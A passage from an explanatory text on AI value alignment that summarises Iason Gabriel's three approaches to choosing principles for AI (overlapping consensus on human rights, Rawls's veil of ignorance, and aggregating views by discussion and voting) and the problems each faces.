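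One way is to look for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the best candidate, since people in many cultures defend them on religious, contractual and practical grounds. Rights against violence have wide support but leave open most questions about how an AI system should behave. Rights to goods such as health care would settle more of those questions, but fewer people support them. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words require. Few of the codes came from Africa or from South and Central America.

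Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. This method takes the apprentice's interests into account without any vote, because anyone behind the veil might turn out to be the apprentice. It also protects Dave from everyone else's wish to remove the pleasure he takes in cracking his knuckles.

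But it does not settle whether the AI system should buy the guard. If only the three workers were in danger, people behind the veil would probably want them to decide for themselves. Fair principles can settle whose decision it is and what nobody may do to an outsider, but the group still has to make the decision. The principles therefore limit what a group may demand of an AI system more than they replace the group's will.

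The third way is to combine people's actual views. Gabriel doubts that an AI system could do this continuously, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and every aggregation rule has faults. He notes that coherent extrapolated volition would need such a rule too. He is more hopeful about discussion and voting on the basic principles, which can show that people have actively endorsed them. A hypothetical choice behind the veil of ignorance may show that a principle is justified, but it does not bind people as their own decision can, because nobody has actually made it.

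This brings back the question of who may vote and by what rule. Gabriel admits that the question threatens a regress, since people may disagree about the rule for choosing a rule. He hopes that public debate can at least identify the better proposals. Smaller groups have settled the question, often by accepting a procedure without agreeing that it is the best one. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices. People would therefore also need to agree on a way to revise the principles after adopting them.
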